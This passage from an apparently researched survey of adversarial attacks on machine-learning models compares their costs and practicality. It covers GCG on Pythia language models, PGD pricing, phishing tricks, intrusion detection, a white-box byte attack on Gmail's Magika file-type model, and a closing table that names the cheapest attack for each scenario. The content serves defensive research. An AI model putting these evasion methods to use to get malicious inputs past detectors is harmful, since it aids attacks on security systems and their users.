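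The compute needed for defence grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much. All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. As a share of pretraining compute, defence compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

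The attacker's compute grew faster than the defender's, because each GCG step takes compute in proportion to N. This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that the attacker's advantage shrinks as models get larger. It doesn't contradict their slope, which compares different amounts of defence for one model.

The exponent was below 1 on the three other tasks as well:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
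|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |

When Canale widened the intervals to allow for having run several analyses, the one for word length became too wide to support a conclusion.

The training procedure is a bigger problem than the width of the intervals. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest five, and lengthened the attacks more slowly for the small ones. This probably inflated the small models' compute figures and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but their range of sizes is too narrow to estimate the exponent precisely. The estimate from those four is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models,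 which are far larger than 2.6 billion parameters and write text instead of sorting it into two classes.

The result also depends on which attack the defender runs during training. Howe and colleagues trained some of the models against random tokens, which take much less compute to produce because they need no gradient. None of those models met the target, and GCG still succeeded on at least 15% of texts however much of this training a model received.

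## Which real attackers the cost stops

An attacker gives up when an attack costs more than it is worth. Compute is only part of that cost, and a very small part for small image models.

### The price of the computation

On ResNet-50, a standard image network, one forward pass takes about 8 billion operations. A 40-step PGD attack takes as much computation as 120 forward passes, or about a trillion operations. Suppose an attacker rents a graphics processor for $2 an hour and gets 100 trillion operations per second out of it. The attacker can then attack 100 images per second, which is 360,000 per hour, or 180,000 per dollar.

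The table covers other attacks under the same assumptions. The purification figure is based on the measured time of 1.5 GPU hours per image, and the other figures are based on operation counts.

| Attack | Target | Inputs per hour | Cost of a million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 14 million | $0.14 |
| PGD, 40 steps | ResNet-50 | 360,000 | $5.60 |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | ResNet-50 | 4,000 | $500 |
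| Carlini–Wagner, 200,000 steps | ResNet-50 | 72 | $28,000 |
| GCG, 500 steps | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 3.4 | $580,000 |
| PGD through a diffusion purifier | Small image classifier | 0.7 | $3 million |

These estimates are rough because prices vary and processors rarely run at full speed. But even if PGD cost ten times as much and only one attempt in ten succeeded, a million successes would cost only $560.

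An engineer's time costs far more than the computation. One hour of work at $50 costs as much as 25 hours on the processor, which is enough for 9 million PGD attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2022 discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the optimisation "is not the expensive part". Building a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale pattern costs more, he said.

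The cost of compute can still deter attackers who need many inputs and earn little from each. Someone who expects to make $1,000 from a million inputs could afford to run PGD on each one, but not GCG. An attacker who needs only one input could afford any attack in the table.

The other obstacles have little to do with compute. To run PGD, an attacker needs the model's weights or a good surrogate, and needs the input before the target receives it. Adapting the attack to a real product takes skill. The attacker also needs a reason to prefer PGD to something simpler.

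### What attackers do instead

Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from universities and security companies, looked for gradient attacks outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The researchers then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and the general look of a page. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, and sent 9,174 of them to human analysts because its classifications were uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded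 were unlike anything in the training data.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, and some pages used several:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the page's images | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |

Anyone with an image editor can do these things, and phishers have used some of them for decades.

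The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because its sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A successful gradient attack could make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and that page would never have reached an analyst. In their slides for a 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker produced it.

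Fooling a classifier may also not be enough. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence:

1. **Automation:** is a script or bot performing the action?
2. **Access:** did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. **Activity:** does the account behave like an ordinary user's?
4. **Application:** does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

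Most research on adversarial examples concerns the kind of classifier found in the application layer. A query attack that sends thousands of similar images in a short time would probably fail at the automation layer. A spammer also learns little from failure, because Facebook doesn't reveal which layer blocked a post. Facebook may delete the post, ban the account, show a puzzle or wait, and its response to the same post can vary.

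A contest in 2021 gives some idea of the human effort involved. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, so that they would fool seven detectors. After each query, a detector returned its estimate of the probability that the page was phishing. Four teams fooled every detector with every page:

| Rank | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
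| 1 | 320 | Two security researchers, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated |

The organisers ranked tied teams by number of queries, so the winners' attack appears to have taken the least effort. The third-placed contestant took fewer days, but the gap in days exaggerates the difference in effort because the winners deliberately waited to see how many queries their rivals would need. Both teams also relied on knowledge of web pages, which a query count doesn't measure.

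Researchers seldom measure this kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

Even an attacker with the skill and the model's weights may have an easier option. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe an attacker who wants to change a cancer diagnosis by altering a medical scan. Anyone who could reach the scan unnoticed could more easily edit the patient's record. Malware writers can use ready-made "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents and require no machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found that attackers of deployed systems have methods other than adversarial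 examples.

### What outsiders can reach

Whether an attacker can access a model depends on how its owner uses it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems. They asked who could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs, and compared the answers with the access that published attacks assume.

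Owners generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. Every type of attack in the study was possible against some of the systems, but researchers tended to assume attackers had too much access, and for query attacks they often assumed more queries than owners allowed. Grosse and colleagues point out that some attacks need few queries, so these limits don't make the systems safe.

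Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, personal contacts and online groups for AI practitioners, so their sample was not random. They also relied on what people reported about their own systems. But they didn't require security knowledge, which should have made the sample broader than those of earlier surveys.

In the talk *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) listed reasons that practitioners had given in an earlier survey for not worrying about adversarial examples. Some said they controlled access to their data, some said the attack was irrelevant to their application, and some doubted that anyone would attack. Controlling access does hinder attackers, but doubting that anyone will attack offers no protection.

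Raff and colleagues judge white-box evasion impractical against a typical company, because anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to cause harm. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model or can only query it. In one test they cite, attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

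They make exceptions for companies whose model has been stolen and for those that install it on customers' computers. The antivirus product Cylance was installed this way. By taking it apart, researchers found text that it associated with trusted programs. Adding this text to malicious files made the product classify them as harmless. The researchers had full access to the product but didn't need a gradient.

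### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts security staff to possible attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that gradient attacks are much harder on network traffic than on images.

The main reason is that the attacker can't change the model's input directly. The attacker sends packets, and software converts them into features such as the length of a connection, the number of packets and the gaps between them. PGD might find a harmful change to these features that no real traffic could produce. Some features depend on the target machine's replies. Others are linked, so an attacker can't lengthen a connection while shortening all the gaps between packets. Changing a packet's header can make the receiver discard it, and changing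 its contents can stop the attack from working.

Outsiders also can't query the system, because only the security staff see its alerts. An attacker who had broken in far enough to read the alerts could use trial and error and wouldn't need gradients.

elShehaby and Matrawy found three more feasible approaches in recent papers, each with a drawback:

| Approach | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Add 1 to 100 random bytes to packets, without feedback | May make the traffic easier to detect |
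| Infer the system's reactions from response times or processor use | Slow, unreliable and liable to attract attention |
| Train a surrogate on captured traffic | The published version assumed access to half the target's training data |

They also tested whether retraining protects a detector. They trained two neural networks and a simpler classifier on traffic recorded in 2018, and retrained each one daily on a mixture of old and new data. The attacker had full access to the first day's model and could change its input features directly. Perturbations computed on that model sharply reduced its accuracy. After one day of retraining, every model had more than 90% accuracy under the same attacks, although the new training data contained no adversarial examples.

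This suggests that secret, frequently updated models are harder to attack with old information. But the experiment covered only two rounds of retraining, and the attacker used a single outdated model. An attacker who trained several surrogates might find perturbations that survived the updates. If the owner published each new model, an attacker could immediately recompute the perturbations for very little money.

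In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) looked for a defence that needs less computation, testing about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors. Attacks with the largest perturbations fooled a network with one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU units less than 30% of the time, but fooled deeper ReLU networks with adversarial training more than 50% of the time.

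Part of this advantage may not be real. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the benefit of ReLU units to gradient masking, in which inactive units block the attacker's gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that relied on blocked gradients, and elShehaby and Matrawy tested only FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD. They regard white-box access to such systems as highly unrealistic and consider simple random changes the most practical attack.

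### The Gmail study

Gmail's file-type model is an example of what can happen when an attacker does have the weights. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail identifies each file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. It identifies the type partly with Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of each file. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

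Gmail used Magika with the same weights that Google had published, so Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues could run a white-box attack on a model inside a commercial product without breaking into anything. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025), they adapted GCG, the search used on language models, to the bytes of a file.

When researchers ignored whether a file would still open, they could fool Magika 90% of the time by changing five bytes. When the file had to keep working, 13 bytes were enough to reach 90% for all seven formats they tested. With Google's permission, they also sent one malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. To do this, they also had to avoid the fixed rules Gmail uses to identify files. Some of the changes this required could make a recipient less likely to open the attachment.

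The group then looked for a defence that would let Google keep a version of Magika public. They assumed that Gmail would run a private version and that the attacker would train surrogates on similar data.

| Defence | Attacker's resources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a different random seed | One surrogate | 35% success with 10 bytes changed |
| Keep secret which parts of the file the model reads | Up to 4,096 surrogates | More than 90% success |
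| Adversarial training against 10 changed bytes | More than 10 bytes changed | Nearly 100% success |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | 512 surrogates | 20% success with 50 bytes changed |

Retraining alone helped against an attacker with one surrogate, but much less against an attacker with many, which is a reason for caution about the intrusion detection result, where the attacker had only one old model. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%. Training against 15 changed bytes lowered it below 90%, which would be a serious problem for a service that handles billions of emails.

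The scrambling defence applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block of 16 bytes before the model reads it. A small change to the file becomes a larger change to the model's input, which the attacker can't predict without the key. The encryption adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would scramble the bytes more thoroughly but make it harder for the model to recognise file types. Google now uses the defence in Gmail.

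A larger change is easier to see in a photograph, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file, so having to change 50 bytes instead of 13 doesn't make the attack four times as hard. Most common formats have room for more than a thousand altered bytes, so an attacker has no reason to stop at 50. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that large enough changes could fool the defended model even when they were random. The bigger obstacles for the attacker are having to train 512 surrogates and failing in four out of five attempts at 50 bytes.

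The study is an exception to the pattern Apruzzese and colleagues found. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner can take a lot of work, so an attacker might find it easier to compute a few bytes that send the file to the wrong scanner. The attack still required expertise in both file formats and machine learning. AI agents are reducing the need for such expertise, and most of the evidence on what real attackers do predates those agents.

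### Inputs that arrive live

Compute time can be a barrier for an attacker when the input is live, so that someone else produces it and the target receives it immediately. With video at 30 frames per second, the attacker has 33 milliseconds per frame. At the speeds measured on GoogLeNet in 2015, FGSM would fall more than two frames behind, and DeepFool would fall 24 frames behind.

Processors are much faster now, but renting more of them doesn't do much to speed up an attack on a single image, because the steps of PGD have to run in sequence. The rate of 100 images per second in the price calculation comes from processing many images at once, so the attack on any one of them could take much longer than a hundredth of a second.

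With speech, the attacker also lacks part of the input. Fitting an attack to a whole sentence requires a recording of that sentence, but by the time the speaker has finished, the recogniser has already received the beginning, and the attacker can't change it, however fast their computer is. Network traffic poses the same problem. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker has to alter live traffic without knowing which packets will come next.

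An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation in advance and add it to each input as it arrives, without computing a new one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues used a universal perturbation to fool radio receivers on 81.7% of packets.

An attacker can also predict the input. Consecutive video frames are usually similar, so an attacker can compute a perturbation for one frame, add it to the next, and improve it with an optimisation step or two as each new frame arrives. With speech, the attacker could forecast the next fraction of a second and compute a perturbation for the forecast. A sudden scene change or an unexpected word would make these attacks less likely to work. A trained generator is faster than PGD, but it still needs the input before it can produce a perturbation.

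An attacker can take as long as they like to prepare a recording to play to a voice assistant or a video to upload, so not all speech and video is live in this sense.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

The rarity of gradient attacks also affects how much a defender should pay to resist them. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one that makes more mistakes on honest inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model is no worse on attacks than on honest inputs, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

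k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p).

This leaves out the cost of training. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the results are:

| Cost of an attack, compared with an ordinary mistake | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 percentage points |
| 10 times | 8.7 percentage points |
| 100 times | 48 percentage points |

The seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 described earlier lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. By this formula, it would be worthwhile if an attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. But the formula overstates the benefit of robust models because it ignores the attacks that still succeed. Under PGD, that network classified only 45.8% of images correctly, so more than half the attacks succeeded. Accounting for them reduces the acceptable loss in the tenfold case to 4.6 points. The training is then worthwhile only if an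 attack does about 17 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first try measures outside the model, such as requiring users to register, checking a sample of predictions by hand and retraining regularly. This is reasonable where attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm. It is riskier where one successful attack can do great harm, because a single determined attacker hardly changes p but can make k very large.

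### The cheapest attack in each case

The table combines these results with those on surrogates, queries and universal perturbations. It covers people's time and the risk of discovery as well as compute, and applies only if the attacker has no easier way to bypass the model, such as editing a patient's record.

| Inputs | Weights | Timing | Cheapest attack | Defence that raises its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
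| One valuable image or file | Public | Known in advance | PGD or a similar search on the model itself | A private version of the model with a secret key |
| One valuable image or file | Secret | Known in advance | A perturbation from a surrogate, improved with queries | Limits on similar queries, and accounts that are hard to open |
| Millions | Public | Known in advance | A few gradient steps for each input | Adversarial training, or a private version of the model |
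| Millions | Secret | Known in advance | Simple tricks such as blurring a logo, or a universal perturbation from a surrogate | Checks on accounts and behaviour, and training on known tricks |
| One or many | Public | Live | A universal perturbation computed on the model itself | Adversarial training, or a private version of the model |
| One or many | Secret, with hidden outputs | Live | Random changes, or a universal perturbation from a surrogate | Frequent retraining, and features that outsiders can't control |
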